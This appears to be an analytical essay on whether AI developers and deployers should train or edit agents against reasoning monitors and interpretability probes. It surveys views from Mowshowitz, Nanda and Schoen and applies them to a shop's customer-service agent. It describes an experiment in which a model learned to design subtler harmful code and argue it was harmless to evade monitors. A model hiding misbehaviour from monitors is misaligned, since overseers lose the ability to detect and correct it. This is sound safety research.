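Yudkowsky warned that optimizing against a detector partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turns this warning into a rule that a developer may train a model on its final output, but never on its reasoning or on the results of a technique for inspecting how it reached that output. Developers rely on those techniques to find out that a model is misbehaving, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised more mildly in January 2026 that, other things being equal, developers should prefer not to train reasoning to look nice.

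Mowshowitz extends the warning beyond training rewards to any use of a monitor's information that affects a model. The essay quotes OpenAI researchers who had fixed flaws in their training environments after a monitor revealed them. The researchers thought this could put "a very slight evolutionary pressure" on the model's reasoning and might favour cheating the monitor couldn't detect, though they hadn't seen evidence of such an effect. Of the concerns raised in this debate, theirs is closest to the case of an engineer who repeatedly edits and reruns a system in response to a monitor's flags.

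In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues against ruling the technique out in advance. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and a model's internals might reveal things its output can't, such as whether it behaved well only because it thought it was being watched. Nanda also doubts that interpretability tools are reliable enough yet to serve as a final test, so developers who keep them out of training may be protecting a test of unproven value. The essay defends research on these methods but leaves open whether companies should use them on their most advanced models.

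Nanda thinks much depends on whether the probe changes during training. If developers train against a fixed probe, they can probably train a new one afterwards and still detect the behaviour. If they keep retraining the probe as they train against it, the model may end up with internal activity that no similar probe can read.

Bronson Schoen, an AI safety researcher, replied that a held-out detector is essential. A developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect the reasoning that led to it, and then the internal activity behind that reasoning. If the developer trains on internal activity and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have hidden it there, and the developer has no earlier stage left to inspect. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already proved that it causes hiding, and thinks the burden of proof should instead fall on those who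 want to use the method. Nanda answered that "held-out detector" covers many tools, and that training against one kind of probe may leave others intact.

Two essays from 2026 propose a compromise in which developers train on several different measures and reserve others for testing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide harmful code from monitors. The model used its reasoning to design subtler attacks when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the code was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. Its reasoning no longer helped when it had to get past both monitors. This suggests that a varied set of monitors is harder to evade, although the evidence is a single experiment on an older model.

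*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* adds that the reserved measures must not share the blind spots of the measures used in training, or fail along with them. The essay considers probes safer to train on than monitors that read reasoning, because developers can build new probes from different data or layers of the model, but no monitor that reads reasoning can detect a plan that no longer appears in the text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that a probe used as a reward for reducing false statements still worked as a monitor afterwards. However, Goodfire sells a training platform that uses this method, and the task was favourable because a model can easily state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise.

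Schoen's argument for a held-out detector applies fully to human adjustment, because it concerns evidence and doesn't depend on how the agent changed. Schoen's point about the burden of proof also applies. If engineers must state a cause for each flag, they have to show that their edit fixes the problem, instead of leaving someone else to show that the edit only hides it.

The warning about selection applies with less certainty, because nobody has measured how many prompt edits it takes to make a monitor uninformative.

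Prompt edits don't change the model's weights, so there is little risk that they will teach it to disguise its internal activity. A probe that reads this activity may still be less accurate on text unlike anything its developers tested, and it needs rechecking when the supplier changes the model. Many deployers can't use probes because they access the model through a service that returns only text.

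Nanda's objection to a complete ban is even stronger for deployers than for developers. Engineers who aren't allowed to act on any flag can't repair the agent, so the shop has to let them learn from at least one monitor. The transcript monitor is a sensible choice because its explanations help engineers find faults. The shop can then reserve the comparison with the order database for release decisions.

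There is less reason to keep a measure secret from engineers when it is close to the harm. If the database comparison covers every form of compensation and the dates are right, an edit that improves its result has reduced unauthorised payments, so engineers could safely use the comparison to guide their edits. The shop would then need random audits mainly to find what the database leaves out, such as store credit or misleading advice.
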